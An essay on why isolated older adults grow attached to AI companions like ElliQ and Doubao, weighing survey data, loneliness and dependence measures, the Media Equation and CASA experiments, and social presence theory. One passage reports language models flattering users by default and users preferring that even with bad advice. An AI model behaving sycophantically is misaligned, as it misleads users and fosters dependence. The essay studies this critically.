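# The Media Equation, social presence and older adults' attachment to AI companions

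## What are AI companions, and what do loneliness, attachment and dependence mean?

AI companions are conversational AI systems that people use for company, for reassurance or to talk about their feelings. Some companies build products for this purpose, and many people use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT in the same way. The users include older adults who live alone, some of whom grow fond of the system even though they know it is a machine. Two theories that predate these products may help explain why. The Media Equation, which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed in the 1990s, holds that people respond to computers socially, as they would to other people, whatever they believe about the machine. Social presence theory concerns the sense of being with another social being, whether that is a person reached through a medium or a machine.

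*To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot* (Saslow, 2026) describes Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old widow on the coast of Washington State. She lived alone, more than 100 miles from her nearest relative, and sometimes went several days without seeing anyone. In the spring of 2023, local firefighters set up ElliQ, a talking robot that looks like a small reading lamp, in her home. When one of them told her she was going to love "her", Worrell corrected him, saying the robot was an "it". She turned down its first offers of games and jokes, but in time she talked with it throughout the day and came home from yoga class with news to tell it. When a lightning storm cut the power and the robot went dark and slumped forward, it broke her heart, and she called the robot "she" when she told her friends about it. She also told them she sometimes worried that she must be simple-minded to care so much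 about a robot.

Her case raises two questions. How far do the Media Equation and social presence theory explain why an isolated older person talks to a machine and grows attached to it? And how does relying on the machine differ from relying on a husband, a daughter or a friend?

### What the systems can do

ElliQ has a head that swivels and lights up beside a touch screen. It converses by voice and stores details from earlier conversations. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts it with devices that wait for a command. ElliQ can speak up when someone walks into the room, suggest stretches, remind the user to take medication or connect a video call with a relative. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes Dena Divelbiss, a 63-year-old in Maryland. ElliQ asks her how she slept at the start of the day and how her day was at the end.

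Saslow heard Dor Skuler, co-founder of ElliQ's Israeli maker, Intuition Robotics, explain to investors how the software times these remarks. It uses what the device can observe and what it has stored about the user's habits to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely the person is to respond. ElliQ talks if the score is high, but if it is slightly lower, the device only shifts on the table, pulses its light or puts something on the screen. The software then ranks a few dozen health goals, such as rest, hydration and contact with the outside world, and picks one. It builds a remark around something personal, so a question about last week's stomach ache also serves a programmed goal.

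On its ElliQ page, Intuition Robotics describes the intended buyer as someone aged 60 or over who lives alone or spends most of the day alone. Few people have bought one. The company has shipped a few thousand since 2023, mostly through nonprofits and state health departments that give them away, which is how Worrell got one. Buyers pay a $250 initial fee and a subscription that starts at $40 a month.

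Voice assistants are far more common. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 24% of Americans aged 65 and over have a smart speaker. The Amazon Echo, which runs Alexa software, answers questions, plays music, sets reminders and, on models with a screen, makes video calls. It mostly waits for the user to speak first. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites a year-long study in which Alexa helped older adults with daily tasks but could not sustain a conversation. That study predates Alexa Plus, which Amazon built on large language models, so the newest version may not have this limit.

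General chatbots such as ChatGPT, or Doubao in China, have no body and rarely start a conversation. But they can talk about nearly anything, by text or voice, and many carry details over from one conversation to the next. Yu Shumin, a 78-year-old retired factory worker in KrASIA's *Auntie AI*, began chatting with Doubao about her symptoms while she was ill in bed. Doubao's advertisements are aimed at people like her. According to KrASIA, they emphasize that users don't need to type, so people who cannot read can use the app, and that it can converse in local dialects. Doubao also addresses older users as "grandpa" or "grandma".

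Dedicated companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika use a similar language model to play a lasting character with a name and a personality, and some send messages unprompted. Very few older Americans use them. In Pew's survey, 1% of people aged 65 and over used Character.AI, while 19% used ChatGPT. Other products are milder. Mikhail (2025), in *The reality of AI's promise to curb older adults' loneliness*, interviewed Brenda Lam, a 69-year-old retired banker in Singapore who talks at least once a week to AMI-Go, a chatbot from a local university and a charity for older people. Products can also change suddenly. Siu, Osawa and Yang report in *Crackdown on AI Lovers Ignites Heartbreak in China* that a new regulation forced Doubao and other services to withdraw their companion characters.

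*Not in the Café*, by LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, reserves the term "AI companion" for systems that start conversations and adapt to the user over time. This narrower definition includes ElliQ and excludes an ordinary Echo running Alexa. But a definition based on how people use a system fits older people's behaviour better than one based on its design. One of the 37 residents of an independent living facility in the paper's focus groups "couldn't manage without her", referring to Alexa.

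### How many older people use AI for company

The answer runs from 1% to 39%, and most of the spread comes from what the surveys counted and whom they asked.

The lowest figure comes from the survey with the clearest question. In February 2026, Pew surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,119 US adults. Among those aged 65 and over, 23% used chatbots, 2% used them for emotional support or advice, and 1% used them for companionship. Among adults under 30, 20% used them for emotional support or advice and 7% for companionship. The question was about chatbots, so these figures may well leave out people who talk to ElliQ or a smart speaker.

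Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May 2026 survey of internet users, put the figure at 14% for the same age group. It counted people as companion users if they had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including company when lonely, discussing feelings, personal advice, romantic chat and entertainment. In the survey's full tables, 72% of companion users aged 45 and over had used AI for entertainment and 13% for loneliness (Rainie and Husser, 2026). If that 13% also held for those over 65, a little under 2% of internet users of that age would be turning to AI because they felt lonely. That is close to Pew's number, so the two surveys are broadly consistent.

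The University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging surveyed 2,883 US adults aged 50 to 97 in February 2025 and found that 12% had ever used AI for "social connection". The question covered Alexa and Siri as well as chatbots, so someone might have said yes because they ask Alexa to ring their sister.

Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 and over in Guangzhou, China, between March and May 2026. Of these, 168 (39%) had used an AI system in the previous three months for company, to share everyday experiences, to express emotions or to seek reassurance. The researchers recruited through six community health centres, chosen partly for their willingness to help, so the figure can't be generalised to the city or the country, but it does show that such use is not rare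 among some groups of older adults.

Interest is much higher than use, at least in the United States. In AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* (2026), 38% of adults aged 50 and over were interested in AI for emotional support. This was still among the less popular options listed (74% were interested in translation), and 68% worried that AI could reduce meaningful human interaction.

### Loneliness is not isolation

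Loneliness is a perceived gap between the relationships a person wants and the ones they have. Social isolation means having few contacts or people to turn to, whether or not the person minds. Fortune (2023) describes a New York State widow named Broadbent, blind and in poor health, who plays the organ at two churches and has visitors every day. She isn't socially isolated, but when the visitors leave she misses having a voice to talk with, and the AI companion ElliQ provides one.

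Researchers measure the two things separately. Two short questionnaires do much of the work, and Chen and colleagues used both.

On the three-item UCLA loneliness scale, people report how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others, but not how many people they know. "Hardly ever" scores 1, "some of the time" 2 and "often" 3, so totals run from 3 to 9, with higher totals indicating more loneliness.

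The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale measures how many people someone is in contact with, could talk to about private matters, and could get help from. Three questions cover relatives and three cover friends. Each answer is scored from 0 for nobody to 5 for nine or more people, so totals range from 0 to 30. A total below 12 means a limited network.

A hypothetical woman in roughly Broadbent's position answers "three or four" to each Lubben question about relatives (3 points each) and "five to eight" to each about friends (4 points each). Her total is 21, well above the threshold of 12. But she often lacks companionship, often feels isolated and sometimes feels left out, so her UCLA score is 8 out of a possible 9. A hypothetical man has one brother and one old friend, and he can confide in both and call on both for help. He scores 1 on every Lubben question, for a total of 6, half the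 threshold. If he is content with the two of them and answers "hardly ever" to every UCLA question, he scores 3, the lowest possible level of loneliness.

Living alone is also different from having a limited social network. In the Guangzhou sample, 67 people lived alone and 100 scored below 12 on the Lubben scale, which indicates a limited network, so at least 33 of those 100 lived with someone.

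The scales also treat AI differently. Chen and colleagues excluded AI systems from the Lubben counts, so talking to Doubao could not directly raise a respondent's score. It could still lower their UCLA score if it made them feel the lack of companionship less. A device that connects people with each other might change both scores. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes an experiment in which Valerie Jones, a communications researcher at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, gave Amazon Echos to 34 people over 50 who lived alone. One of them, a man in his sixties, used his for human contact, video-calling a niece he had not seen for a long time.

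### Use, attachment and dependence

Using an AI system for company is weak evidence of how much it matters to the user. Attachment is a lasting emotional bond with a particular partner that a person seeks out for comfort and misses when it is absent. Most companion users of all ages in Rainie and Husser's Elon survey showed no strong sign of attachment. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Companion users aged 45 and over showed fewer signs of attachment than younger ones; 11% said AI had become something like a friend or confidante, and 55% called it just a tool.

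Emotional dependence means relying on a partner to manage one's feelings, and either becoming distressed when the partner is unavailable or finding it hard to limit contact. Chen and colleagues measured it by asking the 168 users to rate four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements were about relying on AI to calm down when upset, feeling unsettled when the usual application is unavailable, finding it hard to stop or limit conversations, and finding it hard to manage emotions without them. A person's score is the average of the four ratings. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and set no cut-off above which someone counts as dependent. They recorded frequency of use separately because two people can talk to an AI equally often but differ greatly in how much they depend on it.

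Attachment and dependence have one sign in common, distress at absence, so Worrell's reaction to the power cut would count towards both. Dependence also involves trouble limiting contact, or having no other way to steady oneself. Neither is obvious in Worrell, who keeps up a yoga class and stops her car to greet the neighbours. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, is a clearer case of attachment without dependence. After about four years with ElliQ, he compares it to having somebody living with him, which sounds like attachment. But he sometimes tells it to leave him alone for a while, which is close to the opposite of trouble limiting contact.

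### Why age matters, and where studies draw the line

People of any age can be lonely, but older people lose contacts in ways that are hard to reverse. "Their social circle is shrinking," the bioethicist Nancy Berlinger told Mikhail. She said that people have died and the survivors have probably stopped driving. In the Guangzhou sample, 18% had been bereaved within the past year and 17% had difficulty with everyday personal activities. Worrell had outlived four husbands, and scoliosis had bent her so far that she needed three pillows to see over the steering wheel. Giving up driving reduces the number of people someone sees. A husband's death may remove only one person, but he can be the one who heard about every day, and a weekly visitor does not replace that. Talking to a voice companion in the living room requires no driving and, unlike using a chatbot on a phone, no typing.

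"Older", however, has no fixed meaning in this research. The Michigan poll, AARP and Jones all start at 50. Chen and colleagues start at 60, Pew's oldest group starts at 65, and the residents in the focus groups of LaRubbio and colleagues were between 70 and 94. An and colleagues found the same inconsistency when they reviewed 72 papers, so they accepted any study that described its participants as older adults. The age cutoff affects the results. In Pew's survey, 42% of Americans aged 50 to 64 used chatbots, nearly double the share among those aged 65 and over. Many 52-year-olds have a job, a car and living parents, and a finding about "adults over 50" may reflect them more than people in Worrell's position.

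## What does the Media Equation claim, and does it still hold?

Jan Worrell worried that she must be simple-minded to care so much about a robot. If the Media Equation is right, she had no reason to worry, because knowing that a machine is not a person does not stop anyone from responding to it socially. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) applied this claim to television and other media as well as to computers. They rejected the usual excuses, such as that the person is young, inexperienced or distracted. They reported the same responses in every group they had tested, listing children, college students, business people and technology experts, but not older adults.

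Reeves and Nass arrived at the claim by taking established findings about how people treat each other, such as that people like those who praise them, and repeating the original experiments with a computer or television in place of one of the people. By 1996 they had 35 such studies. The ones in which a computer replaces a person belong to a research programme called Computers Are Social Actors (CASA), and these bear most directly on AI companions.

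### From a cue to a response

The proposed mechanism starts with a social cue, a feature that people associate with other people, such as speech, turn-taking or a job that humans usually do. The cue triggers a script, a person's stored knowledge of how a kind of encounter goes. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) gives the example of ordering a beer at a local bar, which people don't have to work out each time. The person then follows the script without considering whether it fits a machine. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called this a mindless response, in which the person attends to cues that suggest a partner and ignores those that reveal a machine. For example, when the tabletop robot ElliQ asks its owner how she slept, the question triggers the script for a morning chat, and she may well answer before considering whether a robot can care.

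Reeves and Nass used evolution to explain why an adult brain would work this way. For nearly all of the 200,000 years that humans have existed, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people had nothing to gain from checking. Television and computers arrived too recently for the brain to have adapted to them, and so "modern media now engage old brains". Their favourite illustration was a congressional hearing on television violence, at which the entertainer Shari Lewis had her puppet, Lamb Chop, make a statement. A senator then asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop, and none of the senators laughed right away.

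People can override their social response to media, much as a viewer of a horror film can keep repeating that it is only a movie. But Reeves and Nass held that this takes effort, is hard to sustain and tends not to happen when people are tired or preoccupied. If so, older people who are ill or exhausted should respond to machines more socially than those who are healthy and rested, though experiments on healthy students cannot show this.

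The evolutionary explanation is the weakest part of the theory. An experiment can show that people are polite to a computer, but not that evolution is the reason. A lifetime of talking only to people could produce the same habit, and Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, allow for either origin. The origin matters because experience with machines could weaken a learned habit, while an evolved response should look the same now as it did in the 1990s.

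Reeves and Nass also insisted that they were not describing anthropomorphism. The word usually covers any attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, but they used it more narrowly for the mistaken belief that an object is human, which they thought was rare. Nass and Moon likewise kept the word for a "thoughtful, sincere belief" that the object has human characteristics. In this sense, someone who thinks her robot gets lonely when she goes out anthropomorphises it, while someone who says goodnight to it but would readily admit that it feels nothing may only be responding mindlessly.

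If people do not notice that they are responding socially, asking them about it is of little use. An older man who tells an interviewer that Alexa is just a machine has given no evidence for or against the theory. Researchers can settle the question only by comparing how people behave in different conditions, which is why they rely so heavily on a handful of laboratory experiments.

### Which machines, and who is speaking?

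CASA was never meant to cover every machine. Gambino and colleagues drew two boundary conditions from Nass's papers. The object must present enough cues for a person to consider it worth a social response, and the person must see the machine as the source of the message, not just a channel for someone else's. Nobody has established how many cues are enough, though Gambino and colleagues suggest that a stapler with googly eyes glued to it has too few.

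Some uses of a device can meet the condition about sources while others don't. The man in Valerie Jones's study who video-called his niece on an Amazon Echo was using it as a channel, and any warmth he felt was presumably for her. If he had asked Alexa for a joke and thanked it, he would have been treating it as a source, and CASA applies only to that kind of use.

In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) concluded that people respond to the computer as an independent source. They were testing the objection that people who are polite to a computer are really being polite to its programmer, which would make their behaviour sensible. Their two studies kept the interaction identical and changed only its description. In the first, some participants were told that they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the programmers of the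 software. If people at a computer already have the programmer in mind, the description should make no difference, but the two groups responded differently. The second study replaced the programmer with a "networker", a hypothetical person elsewhere, and again the groups differed.

The result shows that mentioning a programmer changes how people respond, but not what they have in mind when nobody mentions one. Reeves and Nass had some evidence that people do not think about the programmer unprompted. None of the participants in their politeness experiments said they had done so, and those who used two computers treated them differently even though they all assumed the same programmer was behind both. The objection is even weaker for a language model, because nobody wrote the sentences ChatGPT composes during a conversation, whereas a person had typed every sentence the computers displayed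 in the 1990s.

### The politeness experiment

CASA's best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers in the same way they are polite to each other. According to Nass et al. (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, an interviewer who asks about himself or herself gets more positive and less varied answers than a third party who asks the same question. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the experiment's procedure in detail.

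Thirty Stanford undergraduates took part, ten in each of three conditions. A computer showed each of them 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on the first date, and they indicated how much they already knew about each one. They believed that the computer was using their answers to select facts from a store of 1,000, but everyone saw the same 20 in the same order. They then took a multiple-choice test of 12 questions. The computer told every participant that the same eight answers were correct. It credited this result to the very useful facts it had provided, and said it had therefore "performed extremely well".

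The self-praise made it clear which answer would be polite. Otherwise, the researchers gave the machine as few social cues as they could. It had no voice or face, never referred to itself as "I", and used no language that suggested emotion.

The three groups differed only in how they evaluated the sessions. Ten students used the computer they had just worked on, ten used an identical computer in another room, and ten used pencil and paper. They rated how well adjectives such as "friendly", "competent" and "fair" described the sessions, and the researchers combined the 21 ratings into a single index. The average was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one.

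The gap of 1.1 points was large compared with how much the students differed among themselves. The published test statistic (t = 3.5, with ten people per group) implies a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the gap was roughly one and a half standard deviations. The choice of computer accounted for an estimated 36% of the variation in the index, which is a lot for such a small change. The answers were also more alike on the same computer, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 per adjective against 2.5 on the different one. This fits the rule of manners, since polite answers are more alike than candid ones.

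In another version that Reeves and Nass describe, with 22 people, those who stayed at the same computer gave more positive ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives. The effect also appeared when a paper questionnaire replaced the second computer, and when the computer spoke instead of displaying text, though the voice made people no more polite than text had. All the participants in these experiments used computers daily, and many could program. When the researchers explained their prediction, every participant denied that they would ever change an evaluation to be polite to a computer.

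The repetitions make a fluke less likely, but each condition had only ten people. With groups that small, only a very large difference reaches statistical significance, so significant results from such small experiments tend to exaggerate the effect.

### Favours, teams, flattery and secrets

Being nice on a questionnaire takes no effort, so Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, looked at whether people would also work for a computer that had helped them. Their 76 participants first used a computer that appeared to search the web for information they needed. Half got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. A computer then prompted them to help with a task, which was supposedly to build a colour palette that matched human vision. They could compare as many or as few colours as they liked. Half did this on the computer that had run the search, and the others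 on an identical machine.

Among people who had received good results, those who stayed at the same computer completed 11.0 comparisons on average, while those who moved completed 5.9. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task (104 seconds against 60) and made fewer mistakes. After a poor search, however, people who stayed did less accurate work than those who moved, which Fogg and Nass called retaliation.

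In the lecture slides *Social Aspects of Human-Technology Interaction*, Nass reports that when the favour experiment was repeated in Japan, participants behaved no differently towards the computer that had helped them than towards another one. He suspected that people in a more collectivist culture repay the group as well as the individual, and that a computer's brand might mark its group. A further experiment that varied the brand supported him. People apparently have some flexibility in which machines they treat as one partner. Nass also listed the reliance on American participants among the theory's deficiencies.

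Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, asked 56 students to rank 12 items by their value for surviving in a desert. The students then exchanged views with a computer about each item and could revise their rankings. The researchers told some students they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer". They also varied whether the student and the computer would receive the same evaluation. The computer made the same comments to everyone, and its ranking always differed from the student's to the same degree.

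Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team, found the computer's information better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings further towards the computer's. The team name had no effect on any measure. Gambino and colleagues wrongly summarise this experiment as showing that labelling the computer a teammate made people like it more. If the finding carries over to AI companions, calling a product a friend should have less effect than giving its user a stake in what it does, such as a daily exercise routine that they keep up together.

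Griffin's textbook chapter *The Media Equation*, which shares its title with the book, describes an experiment on flattery. Computers praised some people for their problem-solving and criticised others, regardless of how well they had done. People liked the flattering computers better and rated them as more helpful.

Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, comes closest to what people do with an AI companion, because she studied what leads people to reveal intimate information to a computer. Two factors that matter between people also mattered here: reciprocity, where the computer shares some information about itself before asking for any, and sequence, where the questions start out harmless and gradually become personal. A second experiment found that such exchanges could affect how people behaved in later interactions. A companion chatbot can use both techniques in any conversation and continue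 to do so for months.

### The effect that disappeared

Nobody directly repeated the original politeness experiment for almost thirty years, until Heyselaar did so in 2022 at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts and content. Heyselaar left out the pencil-and-paper group and recruited far more people for the other two. In the new study, 74 people evaluated the tutor on the same computer and 58 on an identical one next door. The participants' average age was 22.7.

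Both groups gave an average of 5.7. The difference in standard deviations (Cohen's d) was −0.03, whereas the original figures imply about 1.6. Answers given on the same computer were no more alike either (2.2 against 2.1).

With groups of this size, the margin of error on d is about a third of a standard deviation either way. The replication therefore rules out an effect anywhere near as large as the original for these participants and machines, but it could have missed a small effect of perhaps 0.2 or 0.3.

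Heyselaar acknowledged several weaknesses. The computers were modern Dells, not the original model, and politeness is only one of the many social rules that CASA researchers have tested. More interestingly, participants in 2022 were used to devices that share everything through the cloud, so they may have assumed that the first computer could access whatever they typed on the second, and been polite on both.

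The averages fit this suspicion fairly well. Both groups gave an average of 5.7, close to the 5.6 that the Stanford students gave when they rated the tutor on its own computer and well above the 4.5 they gave when they rated it elsewhere. The Japanese experiments also suggest that people can extend politeness from one computer to another if they see the two as connected. But comparing averages across three decades and two countries is risky, and the Radboud participants may simply have liked the tutor more. The missing pencil-and-paper group might have helped to decide between these explanations.

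Unless the cloud explanation is right, the result is a serious problem for the claim that everyone responds this way automatically, because thirty years is too short for evolution to have changed the response. But almost everyone in the replication had grown up with the internet, so it cannot show how an 80-year-old would have behaved.

Earlier experiments had also challenged CASA. Gambino and colleagues list several, and Schechtman et al. found that people did much more to establish a relationship when they believed a person, rather than a program, was typing the replies.

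### Tests with language models

The computer in the politeness experiment was not designed to prompt social responses, whereas chatbot makers deliberately choose names, voices and manners for their products. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) accepts that people no longer treat an ordinary desktop computer as a social actor, and examines which features, such as a name, an avatar or a personality, might lead them to do so again.

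Some of the 1990s findings seem to carry over, including that people prefer a computer whose personality resembles their own. Griffin describes how Nass and Reeves programmed one computer, "Max", to give advice confidently ("You should definitely rate the flashlight higher") and another, "Linus", to give the same advice tentatively. Dominant students got on better with Max and submissive students with Linus. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (2026), Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues reported a modern version with language models. In three experiments, each with 100 people, they prompted the models to write like someone with or without symptoms of anxiety, then like an extrovert or an introvert, and finally like an exact mirror or inverse of the participant's personality. Participants were drawn to models that shared their traits, even though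 they knew they were talking to an AI.

This is good evidence that a rule of human attraction can apply to a machine that people know is a machine, but weaker evidence that they apply the rule mindlessly. An anxious person may sensibly prefer replies written in an anxious style, just as a reader may prefer novels about people like herself.

Flattery from computers also still works. In the 1990s an experimenter had to program the compliments, but today's language models often flatter users by default. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, across 11 leading models. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the models were on average 49% more likely than a human to affirm the user's existing view.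 Participants preferred the sycophantic models even when the advice was bad.

Neither of these studies repeats the politeness design, in which people rate a machine either on the machine itself or elsewhere. Repeating it with a chatbot would not be hard. After a conversation, half the users could rate the chatbot in the chat window and half on a paper form that they hand to a researcher. Testing people aged 25 and people aged 80 would also address the age question.

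### Three predictions for older users

At least three explanations are consistent with the replication, and they lead to different expectations about someone like Yu Shumin, the retired factory worker who started using Doubao.

| | An older person new to chatbots | The same person after months of use | Compared with a 25-year-old who uses chatbots daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original theory (Reeves and Nass) | Responds socially | Still responds socially, to the same degree | No difference |
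| Novelty (Heyselaar) | Responds strongly | Response fades | Stronger at first, then similar |
| Learned scripts (Gambino and colleagues) | Falls back on scripts for people | Develops scripts for this machine, which may be more or less warm | Different at first, because the younger person already has scripts for machines |

The case for the original theory rests partly on the participants' experience with computers. If people who used computers daily and wrote their own programs were still polite to one, ignorance of computers cannot be the cause. Lombard and Xu also cite 2004 work by Johnson and colleagues in which people with more computer experience responded more positively to a computer's flattery, which is hard to explain if the response fades with familiarity.

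Heyselaar answers the point about experience by arguing that the Stanford students knew computers as tools for e-mail and word processing, so a computer that praised them and asked for feedback was quite new to them. Other research has found that enthusiasm for new technology declines quickly. In one experiment that Heyselaar cites, people talked with a chatbot over three weeks, and their ratings of its intimacy and likability fell with each conversation. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 experiment, found that a chatbot with a conversational, human style still increased social presence, but most effects were smaller than before.

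Heyselaar argues that CASA succeeded when the technology was new and failed when it was not. The problem with this explanation is that researchers can usually find novelty after the fact. But the failures include a text chatbot from 2003, when few people had used one. Gambino and colleagues also count a 2018 experiment by Carolus and colleagues on politeness towards smartphones as a success, although smartphones were hardly new by then.

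Gambino and colleagues agree that people respond to machines mindlessly, but argue that the scripts they follow need not come from dealing with other people. In 1997 fewer than 40% of American households had a computer, and by 2019, 81% of adults had a smartphone. With this practice, people may have learned separate scripts for machines, and may now apply them with as little thought as the ones they learned from people. Someone who barks "weather" at a smart speaker, for example, is neither being rude nor reasoning about what machines are.

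There is some support for this in how people talk. Speech Technology's *Not-So-Natural Language* (2024) reports on experiments at the University of California, Davis, in which adults and children used longer, higher-pitched speech with a smart speaker than with a person, as if they expected the device to misunderstand them. UC Santa Cruz's *Ph.D. candidate Elise Duffau co-authors article on voice assistant politeness* summarises research which found that people interpret the same polite phrase differently depending on whether they believe a person or an artificial agent produced it.

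Learned scripts can also explain why social responses to a technology grow or decline over time. Gambino and colleagues cite a study in which trust in a smartphone assistant grew over two months and another in which children's social responses to robots declined. But because the account allows for both, it predicts little until someone works out what the scripts contain, and Gambino and colleagues present this as work still to be done.

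The novelty and learned-script accounts are hard to tell apart in older adults. Pew's survey showed that fewer older Americans use chatbots, so older people as a group differ from younger ones in experience as well as age. If older people responded more socially to a chatbot, either account could explain it. Comparing an 80-year-old beginner with a retired programmer of the same age would at least separate age from experience. Following the beginner for six months would then show whether the response fades.

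Novelty does not seem to explain Worrell's fondness for ElliQ, since it grew only gradually, and Anthony Niemiec still valued his after years of use. But journalists do not usually write about people who stop using the robot after three weeks. Both accounts also describe fondness for a machine, which is different from politeness toward it.

### It may depend on the machine and the person

Lombard and Xu tried to fix the theory by no longer assuming that all machines and all users are alike. Their revision, Media Are Social Actors, sorts social cues by strength. Primary cues, such as a face, eye gaze, gestures and a human-sounding voice, can each create the sense of a social partner on their own. Secondary cues, such as size, movement and written language, do not reliably do so. They expect the quality of the cues to matter more than their number.

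They also allow for two routes to a social response. Strong cues tend to produce it mindlessly. When cues are weak, the person has to supply more, like a driver who names a beloved car. They call this mindful anthropomorphism, and the person need not be mistaken about what the object is. On this view, many people should respond socially to a robot such as ElliQ, which speaks and turns its head, with little effort. The response to a chatbot that exchanges typed messages would depend more on the user's willingness to treat it as company. Personality, experience and the wish for social contact also matter, so two widows of the same age with the same device may respond quite differently.

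Lombard and Xu's theory describes older users more plausibly than the claim that everyone responds alike, but it fits the earlier evidence imperfectly. The computer in the politeness experiment had no primary cues, and adding a voice made people no more polite. Lombard and Xu can reply that responsiveness alone may be enough, since the students believed that the tutor was reacting to their answers. But their theory involves so many factors that few results could count against it. They even argue that people who treat a machine differently from a human do not refute it, because people also treat strangers, friends and children differently. The original claim was specific enough that a laboratory study of 132 people could count against it.

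All these accounts rest on experiments with short encounters. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that CASA experiments typically involved a single interaction with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas today's chatbots store information about their users and adapt to them. The teammates experiment lasted about 50 minutes, and the people who returned a computer's favour spent less than two minutes doing so. Such experiments can show that someone will be courteous to a machine, help it or confide in it during one sitting, but not whether anyone missed it the next day.

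## What does social presence theory add?

Social presence theory is about the feeling of company. The Media Equation predicts that people will thank a machine, but they can do that without feeling any less alone. Social presence theory began as a theory about telephones, and researchers had to change it a good deal before it could apply to an AI companion.

### A theory about telephones

In the 1970s the British Post Office, which also ran the telephone network, funded research into what customers thought of different ways of communicating. John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie set out social presence theory in *The Social Psychology of Telecommunications* (1976). They defined social presence as how prominent the other person is in an interaction, and how prominent the relationship becomes as a result. Short and his colleagues considered it a "quality of the medium itself", according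 to *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018), so a telephone had a certain amount of it whoever was on the line.

To measure it, they had people rate each medium, rather than the person at the other end, on seven-point scales from impersonal to personal, unsociable to sociable, insensitive to sensitive and cold to warm. Face-to-face contact scored higher than the telephone, which scored higher than a business letter.

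They explained this by the number of cues each medium carries. Some cues create intimacy, such as eye contact, smiling and sitting close. Others, including a speaker's choice of words, signal how near or distant the speaker feels. Suppose a mother tells her daughter that she is "fine". Across a table, the daughter can see her mother wince. On the telephone she can't see that, but she can hear a flat voice or a pause and ask about it straight away. If the mother writes it in a letter, the daughter has only the word to go on.

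Small changes to the equipment could also affect social presence. Oh and colleagues describe an early study by Christie in which 36 businessmen held discussions in groups of six. The businessmen reported more social presence with a telephone system that used several loudspeakers than with a speakerphone.

Short, Williams and Christie didn't think that more presence was always better, since a routine message needs very little. They also recognised that no system, however sophisticated, will let anyone offer a biscuit to the person at the other end, which they called the "coffee and biscuits problem" (quoted in alexcornell's blog post *Social Presence Theory*, 2019).

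### From the medium to the person using it

The communication researcher Joseph Walther argued in 1992 that social presence depends on how long people have been using a medium. He thought people adapt to a medium with few cues and, given more time, can become as close by text as they would in person. If he is right, presence is not a fixed property of the medium. Most comparisons have found less presence online than face to face, but most were short. Oh and colleagues found an exception in a two-month seminar series, after which the online students reported as much social presence as those who had met in person.

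Researchers therefore began to treat presence as an experience that a medium can encourage, not as a property of the medium. In 1997 Matthew Lombard and Theresa Ditton defined it as an illusion of non-mediation, in which a person fails to notice the medium or responds as if it were not there. The medium may seem to disappear, as when a woman talking to her sister on the telephone forgets the handset. Or it may seem to become a social being itself, as when Jan Worrell came home from yoga with news for ElliQ. Reeves and Nass had studied the second kind of case, so the definition covered their subject as well as the telephone.

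In 2003, Biocca, Harms and Burgoon, in *Toward a More Robust Theory and Measure of Social Presence*, reviewed the competing definitions and measures. They described social presence as a "sense of being with another" and sorted the research on it into three components:

- Co-presence is the sense of not being alone, including awareness of the other and the belief that the other is aware of you.
- Psychological involvement means paying attention to the other, sensing their emotions and feeling that you have some insight into their thoughts and intentions.
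- Behavioural engagement is the sense that what each of you does depends on what the other does.

None of these strictly requires a human partner. An ElliQ owner may notice the robot on the table, feel that it understands she had a bad night, and find that its next question follows from her answer.

Kwan Min Lee explicitly extended social presence to artificial partners in *Presence, Explicated* (2004), which defines presence as "a psychological state in which virtual objects are experienced as actual objects". Social presence is the case in which the object is a social actor. Lee distinguished actors that stand for a real person, such as a daughter's face on a screen, from artificial ones with nobody behind them, such as a character in a video game. Either can have social presence, because the definition depends entirely on how the user experiences the actor. A machine can therefore be the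 social actor itself, rather than only a link to another person as in the 1976 theory.

### Measuring the feeling

The questionnaires changed along with the theory. In *Internal Consistency and Reliability of the Networked Minds Measure of Social Presence*, Harms and Biocca (2004) turned the three components into 36 statements about the partner, which people rate from 1 to 7. The statements range from simple awareness ("I noticed my partner") to emotional influence ("I was sometimes influenced by my partner's moods").

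The statements come in pairs, such as "I could tell how my partner felt" and "My partner could tell how I felt", and the same person rates both. The second rating is therefore a guess about the partner's mind, which nobody checks with the partner. A guess about another person can be right or wrong, but it is unclear whether a chatbot has a mind that the guess could be right or wrong about.

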